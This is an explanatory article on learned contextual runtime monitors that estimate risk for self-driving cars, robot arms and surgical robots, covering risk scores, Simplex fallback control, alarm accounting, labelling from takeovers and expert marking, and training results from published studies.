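# Learned monitors that flag when an autonomous system's situation calls for more caution or human attention

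## What a contextual monitor does

Self-driving cars, robots, drones and other autonomous systems perform well in most conditions and badly in some. A runtime monitor is a component that watches such a system while it operates and reports when a condition for safe operation may not hold. Traditionally, experts write those conditions as rules, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance to an obstacle. A contextual monitor instead uses a model, learned from data, of the system's context, meaning the conditions it is operating in, such as the weather, road type, people nearby, location or current step of its task. When the model's output indicates a problem, the monitor raises an alarm, which may slow the system down, pass control to a simpler controller or call for a person's attention. Most of the research concerns automated driving, with some work on robots, aircraft and medical devices.

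### From rain to alarm

Suppose a neural network is driving a car towards a crowded junction in heavy rain, using camera images to steer and set the speed. *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple monitor built for nearly this case in a driving simulator.

The monitor takes in a short description of the context rather than the camera images: the weather, the time of day, whether the car is at an intersection, and the distances to the nearest visible vehicle and the nearest visible pedestrian. On a real car, other software would have to estimate these from the sensors. The monitor multiplies each item by a learned weight, adds the results to get a number z, and turns z into a probability with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This p is the risk score, an estimate of how likely the car is, under its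 present controller, to break its safety specification, which in this experiment meant crashing or leaving the lane for more than 30 simulation steps.

Some invented numbers show the rest. At a dry junction at noon z might be −2.2, which gives a risk of about 0.10. Heavy rain might add 1.35, and the risk rises to about 0.30. If the designers tolerate a risk of 0.20, that figure is the threshold: the monitor stays silent at the dry junction and raises an alarm at the wet one. The alarm hands the car to a fallback controller, meaning a simpler, more trusted controller that takes over when the main one is not trusted. Here it drives slowly and brakes when a car or pedestrian ahead comes too close. (The full version is more elaborate. The car carries up to 15 networks, the monitor picks the one with the lowest risk, and it falls back only if even that one exceeds the tolerance.)

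The calculation is easier than identifying the context it depends on. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues trained separate controllers for heavy rain at noon and heavy rain at sunset, and found the two contexts so alike that the monitor did not reliably pick the intended controller. This did little harm because the two controllers drove about equally well. But a monitor can only distinguish conditions that differ in its inputs, and *CUBICS* (2026), which estimates a component's performance in each situation, adds that it may be uncertain whether it is raining or dark at all.

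### Three reasons for an alarm

The risk of 0.30 in the example combines the danger of the situation with the weaknesses of the network. A pedestrian close to the road is a hazard for any driver, while rain may matter mostly because this particular network steers badly in it. An alarm may also be warranted because the situation is unfamiliar, with an input unlike the data used to train the model (an out-of-distribution input). All three reasons might apply at once in a blizzard, but any of them can easily occur without the others.

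A system's surroundings can be dangerous even when the system has no weakness. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, according to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected the child and slowed (The Washington Times, 2026). If that is right, the car's perception worked, and a school drop-off is an ordinary situation. The reasons for caution were present in the street before the child appeared. The regulator is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school and the young pedestrians, according to ABC News' *Federal officials investigate after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child near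 elementary school* (2026).

A system can also be weak in ordinary conditions. NHTSA is investigating nine crashes involving Tesla's driving system, FSD, and has asked the company how well the system detects poor visibility from glare, fog and airborne dust, conditions the agency describes as "relatively common". A monitor that flagged only novel conditions could easily miss fog, especially if the training drives included plenty of it. Tesla's system already has a runtime monitor for poor visibility, and the alleged defect is in that monitor. NHTSA describes a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver properly, in a population of about 2.4 million vehicles.

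Unfamiliarity may be harmless. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test photographs until an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 38%. The classifier still recognised a cat in one heavily brightened photograph, so a monitor that rejected the image as unfamiliar would have discarded a correct answer. The same classifier misclassified an unaltered photograph of a frog. Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect novelty detector, which never confused familiar and unfamiliar images. Even in the most favourable case, where the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object the classifier had never learned, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors because they were on familiar images.

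The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. A vehicle should slow down on a street full of children, even if its driver is flawless. If glare blinds a camera, a controller that does not depend on that camera should take over. Unfamiliarity is only indirect evidence that something may go wrong, so stopping the system every time it meets something unfamiliar would cause many unnecessary stops.

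### Awareness in people and in machines

People who study drivers and pilots mean more by being "aware" of a situation than the monitoring described so far. The most widely cited account, from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, divides situation awareness into three levels. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* applies this account to driving. Perception is noticing the relevant things in the surroundings, comprehension is working out what they mean together, and projection is anticipating what they will do next. A driver at the wet junction sees a woman with an umbrella at the kerb, realises that the umbrella hides the car from her, and expects that she may step out.

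The monitor's 0.30 contains none of this. The same figure could come from a pedestrian at the kerb or from worse rain at an empty junction, and someone who sees only the figure can't tell the cause. *Analyzing Factors Influencing Situation Awareness in Autonomous Vehicles* describes parts of an autonomous car that loosely match Endsley's levels, starting with lidar, radar and cameras for perception. The contextual monitor's score is only a statistical summary of how often things went wrong in similar conditions, so it can be accurate and useful without the monitor comprehending the situation.

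"Heightened awareness" in a machine is a change of settings. *Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that warns earlier and brakes more conservatively on a rainy street than on a dry one. Cruise control can leave a longer gap to the car ahead in poor visibility. Liu and colleagues also want vehicles to use little sensing and computation in routine driving and to increase both quickly when risk rises.

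In a conditionally automated car, the driver may be busy with something else until the car asks for help, and must then rebuild an understanding of the road before making any decision. According to *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, the longer this takes, the greater the risk. A disengagement is the end of automated control, whether the system or a person starts it. A takeover is a person's resumption of control from the automation. Lead time is the time between an alarm and the event it warns of. The monitor of Luque-Cerpa and colleagues needs less than five millionths of a second to choose a controller, so nearly all the delay in a takeover comes from the person. An alarm one second before a collision may be too late to help a driver who is reading, but the car could still brake automatically.

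### Where contextual monitors fit among other monitors

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that nothing on board a car holds the correct answer to whether a pedestrian is there, so monitors have to look for errors indirectly. They can compare different sensors, check outputs against known physics, look for objects that vanish between one frame and the next, or inspect the network's internal activity. Most of these checks find an error only after it has begun, and detection takes time. Cheng and colleagues treat ten frames a second as a realistic rate for a perception system. At that rate, a car going 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres per frame, so if an error goes unnoticed for five frames, the car travels about 7 metres before it begins to brake. Monitoring context is attractive largely because rain and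 crowds can be observed earlier than the errors themselves.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three categories according to the threat they address. Monitors in one category check that a system is within its operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers intend it to operate. For an aircraft that lands by camera, these conditions might include clear daylight and an approach angle within set limits. Such monitors mostly check written rules, often using extra sensors, and engineers can verify them.

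Out-of-distribution monitors compare the input with the training data, for example by checking whether an image is brighter than nearly all the training images. Developers generally collect training data to represent the operational design domain, so Dario and colleagues draw the familiar inputs as a region inside that domain. In their own landing experiment, however, only about 64% of the training images initially met the domain's definition.

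The remaining category, out-of-model-scope monitoring, examines the model's internal activity or outputs for signs that it is failing on the present input. This requires running the model. Dario and colleagues put checks on the domain and the input earlier in the sequence because those checks can reject a case before the model runs.

Researchers do not agree on terminology. Guérin and colleagues count an input as out of model scope whenever the model gets it wrong, regardless of which signals the monitor uses to detect the error. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term only for inputs that fail to activate the internal features that a prediction depends on. It also attributes a different three-way division to the European aviation regulator EASA: the input, the output and the "situation representation".

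Contextual monitors do not fit neatly into any one of Dario and colleagues' three categories. The monitor in the rain example uses much the same signals as an operational-design-domain monitor, such as weather and road type, but it applies learned weights instead of rules. Like out-of-model-scope monitoring, it is aimed at failures of the controller, but it does not use the controller's internal state. A contextual monitor that learned only which contexts are usual would be an out-of-distribution monitor. The school street at drop-off time has no obvious place in the scheme, because all three categories concern threats to the model's correctness. A car can be going too fast even when it is inside its design domain, in a familiar setting and correct about every object in view.

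### The Simplex architecture

A monitor's alarm has to trigger a response, usually through the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed as a way to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems without endangering them. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts: a high-performance controller that can't be fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The high-performance controller normally runs the system. When the monitor detects a dangerous state, it disconnects that controller and uses the safe one's output, then switches back once conditions allow. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats it as fundamental that the safe controller need not do the same job as the one it replaces. The safe controller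 can, for example, slow the system to a halt if halting is safe.

The monitor must also switch to the safe controller while recovery is still possible. Nesti and colleagues tried the arrangement on systems including a pendulum that must be kept balanced upright, which the safe controller can't bring back once it has tipped too far. Engineers can calculate a region of states from which the pendulum is certain to recover, but nobody has equations for doing the same at a crowded junction in the rain.

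Simplex gets its assurance from a monitor and a fallback controller that engineers can verify. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), including Lui Sha, who originated Simplex, call the limited performance of verifiable monitors a major bottleneck. A learned contextual monitor can take account of conditions that no one knows how to write as a rule, but its guarantee is weaker. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues prove a bound on how far their monitor falls short of the best monitor of the same form, assuming that risk follows the logistic formula. The bound is useful, but it does not prove that the car will avoid a crash. Their fallback controller also relies on the simulator's built-in lane-following, which is not available on a real street.

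### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

The basic accounting is the same for any architecture. In an invented example, a monitor faces 10,000 situations, of which 100 need an alarm.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm needed | 80 (hits) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| No alarm needed | 495 (false alarms) | 9,405 (correct silences) | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of situations needing an alarm that get one, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of situations needing no alarm that get one anyway, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision, the share of alarms that are justified, is still only 80 out of 575, or about 14%, so roughly six alarms in seven are needless.

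Precision is low because of the base rate, which is how often the situation to be detected occurs in ordinary operation, here 1%. With the same recall and false-positive rate but a base rate of 10%, precision would be 64%. Researchers often summarize detection quality with the AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Its chance level equals the base rate, so an AUPRC of 0.10 is ten times the chance level when the base rate is 1%, but no better than chance when it is 10%.

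According to Guérin and colleagues, misses harm safety and false alarms harm availability, the system's readiness to do its job. Dario and colleagues measure each effect as a share of all situations. For this table, the hits give a safety gain of 0.8%, the misses a residual hazard of 0.2%, and the false alarms an availability cost of just under 5%.

Even the safety gain is calculated from alarms rather than accidents. A correct alarm may come too late for the fallback controller to help, or switching to that controller may create a new hazard, such as a car braking hard in front of a lorry. Measuring the effect on safety requires a closed-loop test, in which the alarm changes what the system does.

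## Specifying the alarm and the monitor's inputs

The invented example above assumed that 100 of the 10,000 situations needed an alarm. With real data, developers must decide which situations need one before a monitor can learn to recognise them. They label each moment of recorded or simulated operation 1 if the monitor should raise an alarm and 0 if it should stay silent. The monitor learns whatever pattern the labels contain, including any mistakes. The developers must also choose the monitor's inputs.

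### Takeovers as labels

Disengagements look like ready-made labels because test drivers already produce them, and each one comes with a date and a reason. California began collecting them in 2014 from companies testing on its roads. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defined a disengagement narrowly, as a case where the technology fails or where safe operation requires the driver to take control immediately (definition reproduced in *Developing IncidentUI*, 2023).

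Drivers take over for many other reasons. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) describes an earlier study of the records up to 2020, in which test drivers had started 80% of the disengagements because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or they did not trust the car enough to wait. Engineers caused some other disengagements on purpose by injecting faults, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021). A monitor trained on such records would largely learn when test drivers get nervous. An experienced driver's unease is some evidence of danger, but many of the resulting alarms would be needless.

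The records also omit some dangers. Sometimes neither the car nor the driver recognises a hazard, and an accident is avoided only by what Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, call "good luck". The log then shows ordinary driving, and the monitor learns to treat that situation as safe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds sensor failures that another safeguard compensated for before anyone had to intervene. The labels may also drift. Zhao and colleagues expect drivers to become less alert and more trusting as the automation improves, so drivers could stop taking over at a junction even though it is no safer than before.

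Another weakness of the public records is that they contain very little detail. Ward found only 312 distinct descriptions among the 6,584 disengagements in the 2023 reports, because companies wrote them from templates. One template gives the root cause as "object, lane detection or other issue".

A company with its own sensor logs could improve its labels by simulating what would have happened without each human takeover and keeping only the takeovers that prevented a collision. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles of driving, uses such simulations to count the collisions that takeovers prevented, alongside actual collisions. The results depend on how realistically the simulated drivers and pedestrians behave, and the method misses dangers that nobody noticed, because there is no takeover to simulate.

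California has now dropped the measure. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old rule included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). These events would make cleaner but narrower labels, since a car in perfect working order that drives too fast past a school has no system failure to report.

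### Rules, disagreements and human reactions

Developers can avoid relying on a driver's judgment by writing a rule, such as the rain monitor's limit of 30 simulation steps outside the lane. They can apply such a rule to thousands of simulated drives with almost no effort, and it always labels the same drive the same way. But it labels 30 steps outside the lane as safe and 31 as unsafe, and it doesn't account for anything the developers left out, such as speed near a school.

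Another option is to compare what the automation would have done with what a human driver did on the same road, and to label the large differences. This produces labels from ordinary drives without any takeover. But it flags harmless differences, such as a driver pulling over to take a phone call, and it misses a cyclist whom both the driver and the automation overlook.

Human reactions might give earlier labels. A driver's gaze, heart rate or foot may respond to a hazard before anything has gone wrong, and Liu and colleagues list gaze among the signals a car can record in the cabin. Nvidia has used a cruder measure, a questionnaire after every disengagement about how comfortable the ride was. All of these measures are limited because people also react to billboards and quarrels with passengers, and don't react to hazards they haven't seen. Someone only supervising the car may also react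 less than someone driving it.

### Experts marking episodes

An expert can watch the system work and mark which moments were risky. In *ILeSiA*, Vanc, Franzese and colleagues (2024) built a monitor this way for a robot arm with a camera near its gripper. The arm's three jobs on a test board were picking up a peg, opening a small door and putting the peg back. A person guided the arm through each job once, then watched it repeat the job and pressed a button to mark camera frames as safe or risky.

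The monitor first compresses each frame into 12 numbers with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to shrink an image and rebuild it. It adds a thirteenth number, the fraction of the job completed so far. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar past examples and also reports how uncertain it is, then produces an estimated risk μ and an uncertainty σ. The risk score is

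r = μ + σ, limited to between 0 and 1,

and the arm pauses if r exceeds 0.5. A frame unlike anything in the training data has a large σ, so it can trigger a pause even though nobody ever marked such a frame as risky. The supervisor then says whether the pause was justified, and the answer becomes a new label.

On faults of kinds it had trained on, the monitor was between 92% and 99% accurate, depending on the job. It also recognised 85 of 100 samples of new faults, such as a human hand or tangled cables in view, while an ordinary neural network recognised 38. All 100 samples were faults, though, so a monitor that constantly paused the arm would have scored 100. The door job with familiar faults gives better evidence against constant pausing, because the monitor caught every fault and gave only one false alarm. The tests took place in a laboratory with steady lighting.

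Experts find it hard to say when a danger begins. Vanc and colleagues could not tell exactly where each fault started or ended, so from runs with a fault they trained only on the frames the supervisor had explicitly marked. Experts also miss whatever the camera doesn't show them, and their time is expensive. A few supervised runs are enough for tasks involving a peg and a door, but a system operating in a city would need far more.

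### Normal in one setting, abnormal in another

The door job shows why a monitor needs context. The door must be closed when the job starts and open when it ends, so a picture of an open door means a fault at the start and success at the end. The monitor can tell these apart only because it receives the fraction of the job completed.

A contextual anomaly is something that is normal in one setting and abnormal in another. In *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021) include it in their classification of corner cases, which are unexpected situations that a car's vision system may not handle. They order the levels of the classification by how hard detection is in theory, starting with the easiest.

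| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Part or all of the image | A leaf on the windscreen, or glare at the end of a tunnel |
| Domain | The general conditions | Heavy snow, or a first drive in Britain, on the left |
| Object | A single thing | A bear in a residential street |
| Scene | The place or number of familiar things | A fallen tree in the road, or a demonstration |
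| Scenario | How events unfold over several images | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer |

Breitenstein and colleagues call a fallen tree on the road a "contextual anomaly", meaning a known object in an unusual location. They call a demonstration a "collective anomaly", because people in a street are normal and only their number is unusual. A detector that recognises trees and roads perfectly will not flag the fallen tree unless the system also represents where trees belong.

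Not every corner case is dangerous. For example, the scenario level includes joining a motorway for the first time. Developers who collect corner cases as training examples therefore still have to decide which ones should trigger an alarm.

### Choosing what the monitor sees

The simplest inputs are variables that an engineer picks by hand, like the weather and distances in the rain example. Liu and colleagues sort the candidate variables for a car into six groups: the map, nearby road users, environmental conditions, traffic rules, the state of the vehicle and its occupants, and data from roadside infrastructure. An engineer can read the list, check each value and notice if something is missing. A short list can be enough. In one test on surgical robots, a monitor that received only the position, rotation and gripper angle of the instruments did as well as one that received every motion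 variable. Both correctly classified 76% of the unsafe movements and 73% of the safe ones.

Learned features save the engineer from choosing features by hand, but the network may discard information the monitor needs. The autoencoder in ILeSiA compressed each image to 12 numbers and learned to rebuild the whole image from them. A slightly rotated peg changes few pixels, so the 12 numbers often did not capture the rotation clearly, although the arm fails to grasp a peg that is more than 30 degrees out of line. In one run the rebuilt image left out the peg entirely, and a false alarm followed. Keeping more numbers was not a simple fix, because with more than 16 the monitor became uncertain even about familiar images.

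A car could also look up how the automation has performed at its current location. A record of hard braking on 5 of the last 200 visits to a junction is useful even if no one knows the cause. However, a new street has no record, and an existing record may be out of date after a software update. Zhao and colleagues warn that an update can make a car less reliable even when reliability is generally improving, so a good history under the old software is weak evidence about the new software.

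*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of monitoring for machine-learning models in use. It defines context as any information beyond a model's inputs, predictions and correct answers. The review classifies context by what it concerns (the natural environment or the technical infrastructure), by which aspect of that subject it describes (its current state, its structure or the properties it ought to have), and by whether the representation is formal or informal.

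In their example, a website's visits from younger users suddenly drop. If the cause is an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, no action is needed. A competitor's sale calls for retraining the model, and a fault in the data pipeline calls for a repair. The visitor numbers alone don't show which of these happened. Similarly, a car may suddenly detect fewer pedestrians because the street is quiet, the lens is dirty or the latest update is faulty, so the monitor's inputs should include sensor health and software version.

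### The current step of a task

Surgical robots provide the most developed example of monitoring by task step. A surgeon moves the instruments from a console, so these robots are not autonomous, and the monitor checks for human errors as well as technical faults.

Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh (2019), in *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery*, trained a monitor on ten fault-free runs by five people who had never used the console. The task imitated the removal of dead tissue: the robot grabbed a block, carried it to a receptacle and dropped it in. An algorithm groups similar joint readings to find where one subtask ends and the next begins. For each subtask, the monitor stores the highest and lowest position and gripper angle from the correct runs, since a wide-open gripper is correct over the receptacle but wrong on the way there. During operation, the monitor identifies the current subtask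 and raises an alarm when a reading leaves the stored range.

The test consisted of 36 trials with artificial faults, 16 of which ended in a real failure. The monitor predicted all 16, on average 1.7 seconds ahead for sudden jumps of the instrument and 14.4 seconds ahead for dropped blocks. It gave 9 false alarms in the 20 trials without a failure. Widening each range by one standard deviation reduced the false alarms to one, but the monitor then missed all ten failures that followed sudden jumps.

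*Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) replaced the fixed ranges with neural networks. One network infers the current gesture, such as positioning the needle, and a second network, trained on that gesture alone, judges whether the movement is erroneous. For comparison, Yasar and Alemzadeh trained a single network on all gestures together. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. A negative lead time means the alarm came after the error.

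| Task | Gesture information | F1 | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing | None | 0.72 | +221 ms |
| Suturing | Estimated | 0.76 | −57 ms |
| Suturing | True | 0.79 | +53 ms |
| Block transfer | None | 0.73 | −457 ms |
| Block transfer | Estimated | 0.88 | −1,693 ms |

Identifying the gesture before checking it for errors made the monitor more accurate, especially at block transfer, but also slower. The paper's abstract gives the times of 57 and 1,693 milliseconds without their minus signs, so a reader could easily mistake these delays for advance warning. The averages are rough because the times varied by about a second in suturing and by more than four seconds in block transfer, and because the suturing labels marked a whole gesture as erroneous even if the mistake came late in it. Every version of the monitor caught fewer than half of the errors early.

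Training a separate monitor for each step of a task leaves less data for each one. In *Runtime Detection of Executional Errors in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, Li, Hutchinson and Alemzadeh (2022) had only 29 examples of reaching for the needle during suturing, 8 of them erroneous. F1 ranged from 0.24 to 0.90 when they trained their best type of network separately for each gesture in each task, and from 0.87 to 0.95 when they pooled each gesture's data across two tasks. The same gesture tends to go wrong in the same way in both tasks, so pooling added relevant examples. For a car, this suggests training one monitor on wet junctions from several cities before trying to build one for each city.

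A description can be more detailed than the gesture and cover how objects relate to one another, for example that the left gripper is holding the thread while the right one touches the needle. Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh (2026), in *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, gave a network short written descriptions of such relations along with the video. On practice exercises, the descriptions made no clear difference to F1, which was 0.719 from video alone, 0.712 with descriptions of gestures and 0.724 with descriptions of relations.

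On videos of real operations the gain looks large, from 0.590 with video alone to 0.746 with relations and likely errors described. But roughly 40% of the clips contained an error, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every clip would score about 0.57. The network that received descriptions also had a more elaborate design than the one that did not, and an earlier system with gesture descriptions scored only 0.580 on the same operations. How much of the gain comes from the relations themselves is therefore unclear. (Other monitors learn which objects usually belong together, without any written descriptions.)

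### Inputs that are missing or uncertain

A monitor's training labels can use information from after the moment being judged, such as whether the driver braked two seconds later, but its inputs can include only what is available at that moment. Recorded data makes it easy to use later information as input by mistake, because the same file contains what happened next. Roodabeh and colleagues point out that two earlier detectors of surgical errors can't run on live video, one because it processes the complete recording and the other because its design is non-causal, meaning that its output at one moment can depend on later frames. Simulators make a similar mistake easy, since they supply the exact weather and the exact distance to every pedestrian, which a deployed system may not have.

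Even a variable that the car can observe is usually an estimate. Suppose the designers of the rain monitor tolerate a risk of 0.15, and the car's software puts the chance of heavy rain at 40%. The risk was 0.30 in rain and 0.10 in the dry. If the monitor uses only the risk for the more likely weather, it gets 0.10 and raises no alarm. If it weights both possibilities, the risk is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.18, and it raises the alarm. Weighting is the better method as long as the 40% is well calibrated, but it doesn't help when the software gives a high probability to the wrong weather.

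When the suturing monitor used estimated instead of true gestures, F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.76 and the average alarm came about a tenth of a second later. The loss was small partly because different gestures can go wrong in the same way, for instance when the needle holder leaves the camera's view, so the monitor could misidentify the gesture and still judge correctly whether to raise an alarm. A mistake about the context would matter more where two contexts call for opposite judgments, as with the open door.

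Some context is missing altogether. A beacon at a roadworks site can warn an approaching car, but the absence of a signal could mean either that the road is clear or that the site has no beacon. Liu and colleagues list missing and unreliable context among the open problems. A monitor should at least receive "unknown" as a separate value, so that it doesn't treat a missing signal as evidence of safety.

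### A specification for a delivery robot

Consider a robot that carries parcels along pavements and crosses streets at up to 1.5 metres per second. A remote operator needs about six seconds to understand the scene and take over. All the figures here are invented.

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Target event | The robot passes within 0.3 m of a person at more than 1 m/s, or is in the roadway with a vehicle less than 3 s away |
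| Horizon | The next 10 s |
| Inputs | Speed; step of the trip (pavement, waiting, crossing); distance and direction of people and vehicles; light and rain; width of the pavement; time of day and nearby schools; camera health; past events at this spot under the current software; "unknown" for any missing value |
| Label source | The written rule, applied to logs; simulated replays of operator takeovers; expert marking of randomly chosen video |
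| Known gaps | New streets, people whom the robot fails to detect, and harms outside the rule, such as blocking a wheelchair user |

Each moment gets the label 1 if the target event happens within the following 10 seconds, and 0 otherwise. The horizon has to be longer than the six seconds the operator needs to respond, or even a perfect monitor would raise the alarm too late.

If an operator takes over and stops the robot in time, the event doesn't happen, so the rule alone would label a dangerous moment 0. The developers therefore replay each takeover in simulation and label it 1 if the event would have happened without it.

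The experts are needed because the rule measures the distance to people with the robot's own detector, which also supplies the monitor's inputs. If the detector misses a child, the child appears in neither the inputs nor the labels, and the trip is logged as safe. An expert watching the video can see the child and correct the label. The monitor still won't receive the child's position, so it can learn from the correction only if such misses tend to occur with other inputs it does receive, such as the time of day and the presence of a nearby school.

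## Training on recorded drives

Once every recorded moment has a label and a set of inputs, training the monitor is fairly routine. The monitor is usually a neural network that outputs a risk score p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to make a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = −ln p if the label is 1, and −ln(1 − p) if the label is 0.

If the network assigns a moment a risk of 0.30, the penalty is 1.20 when the label is 1 and 0.36 when it is 0. Training therefore pushes the network to give high values to moments that resemble those labelled 1. Researchers mostly agree on this procedure, but they differ widely on what counts as a failure and which uneventful moments to compare failures with. Partly for that reason, their results range from very good to hardly better than chance.

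### Learning from a driving model's errors

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, got their labels by comparing a driving model with a human driver. The driving model was a network that they trained on recordings of human driving in Switzerland. Four times a second, it received the latest camera images and the car's recent speed and steering, and predicted the speed and steering-wheel angle the driver would choose. The network never controlled a car. Hecker and colleagues counted a failure whenever the prediction was too far from what the driver did:

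failure if |A − Â| ≥ T_A or |S − Ŝ| ≥ T_S,

where A and S are the driver's steering angle and speed, Â and Ŝ are the network's predictions, and T_A and T_S are thresholds. The loosest thresholds were 10° and 5 km/h. If the driver turns the wheel by 30° and the network predicts 17°, that is a failure even if the speed is exactly right.

A monitor that reported only present errors would give no advance warning, so Hecker and colleagues gave a moment the label 1 if a failure occurred then or at any of the next eight time steps. Those steps cover two seconds, in which a car going 50 km/h travels 28 metres.

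The driving network learned from one third of about 150,000 recorded sequences, the monitor learned from another third, and the last third was used to test both. The monitor needs separate recordings because a network usually makes fewer errors on the examples it learned from than on new ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the driving network fails at 3% of the junctions in its training recordings, which it has partly memorised, and at 20% of new junctions. A monitor trained on those same recordings would learn that junctions are nearly always safe. Training it on separate recordings exposes it to the errors the driving network makes in unfamiliar situations, which it will have to predict in use.

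Hecker and colleagues measured the benefit by supposing that a person drove whenever the monitor's risk score was highest, and comparing this with a person who drove just as much but at regular intervals. When the person drove 25% of the time, the monitor's safety gain over regular intervals was 19.0% with the strictest thresholds (5° and 2 km/h), 64.7% with the middle ones and 153.7% with the loosest. The paper gives no formula for the gain, but the figures fit a comparison of how many failures remain. Regular intervals would leave about 75% of the failures, so a gain of 153.7% would mean that the monitor left about 30%. The monitor also beat a method that gave the person control when the driving network was most uncertain.

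These gains measure agreement with a human driver, which is only loosely related to safety. The label treats the human as correct, so the calculation counts no failures while the person drives and leaves out any mistakes people make while taking over. The driving network also failed most often at junctions, partly because it had no information about the route. If the driver turned left where the network predicted going straight on, the moment counted as a failure, although both choices may have been safe. The monitor therefore learned, in part, to recognise places where routes divide. Giving the network a route would remove many of these failures, but the monitor would then need new labels. Developers can produce these easily by running the new network on the old recordings and comparing it with the driver again.

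### Learning from takeovers on test drives

A takeover on a test drive is closer to real danger, because either the car triggered it or a trained driver decided at the time that the automation should stop. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues used such takeovers from BMW's prototype self-driving cars in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State and Camera Information* (2020). Kuhn's later dissertation, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), describes the data and method in detail.

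Kuhn labelled the full ten seconds of driving before each of 2,549 disengagements as failure, and used an equal number of random ten-second clips of undisturbed driving as successes. The clips total 14 hours, but collecting them took six months of BMW test drives around Munich.

One model received the state of the vehicle: its speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and rate of turn. Another received camera images in a form that emphasises movement. Kuhn subtracted each image from the one a second later, so that a car cutting in stood out and the unchanging parts of the road mostly disappeared. Each model used three seconds of data and produced its own failure probability. Fusing them took only an average:

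p = (p_camera + p_state) / 2.

If the camera model gives a risk of 0.8 at a crowded junction and the state model gives 0.4 because the car is still moving smoothly, the combined risk is their average, 0.6. Averaging helps because the models are good at different things. Kuhn and colleagues found that the camera model recognised difficult situations several seconds ahead, while the state model picked up the sudden braking or swerving just before a failure.

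The combined monitor was more than 85% accurate seven seconds before a disengagement, at a false-positive rate of 20%. In the dissertation, Kuhn added a third model that used the car's planned path for the next three seconds. Before a disengagement, the car often changed its plan repeatedly. The planned paths also curved more sharply, by more than 45° on average in the last four seconds, compared with about 25° in undisturbed driving. With all three models, the monitor caught over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, at a false-positive rate below 15%.

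Kuhn's dissertation uses "accuracy" for two different measures. For the overall results, it is an average over both kinds of clip and all time steps, so a monitor that constantly raised an alarm would score 50%. For the result at seven seconds, it is the share of disengagements that the monitor caught, which is recall. The 85% in the 2020 paper is probably also recall. (If it were accuracy over equal numbers of both kinds of clip, a false-positive rate of 20% would imply a recall of at least 90%.) Seven seconds was the earliest possible prediction because the clips last ten seconds and the models need three seconds of data. TUM's press release, *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, gives the 85% and the seven seconds but omits the false-positive rate.

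### The effect of choosing the clips

Half of Kuhn's clips end in a disengagement, a far higher share than in ordinary driving. On these clips, a monitor with 85% recall and a 20% false-positive rate has a precision of 81%. If only 1% of driving falls in the ten seconds before a disengagement, the monitor's precision drops to about 4%, and it raises many false alarms per hour. Its risk scores also become too high. A score of 0.9 that is well calibrated on the balanced clips corresponds to a risk of only about 8% when the base rate is 1%.

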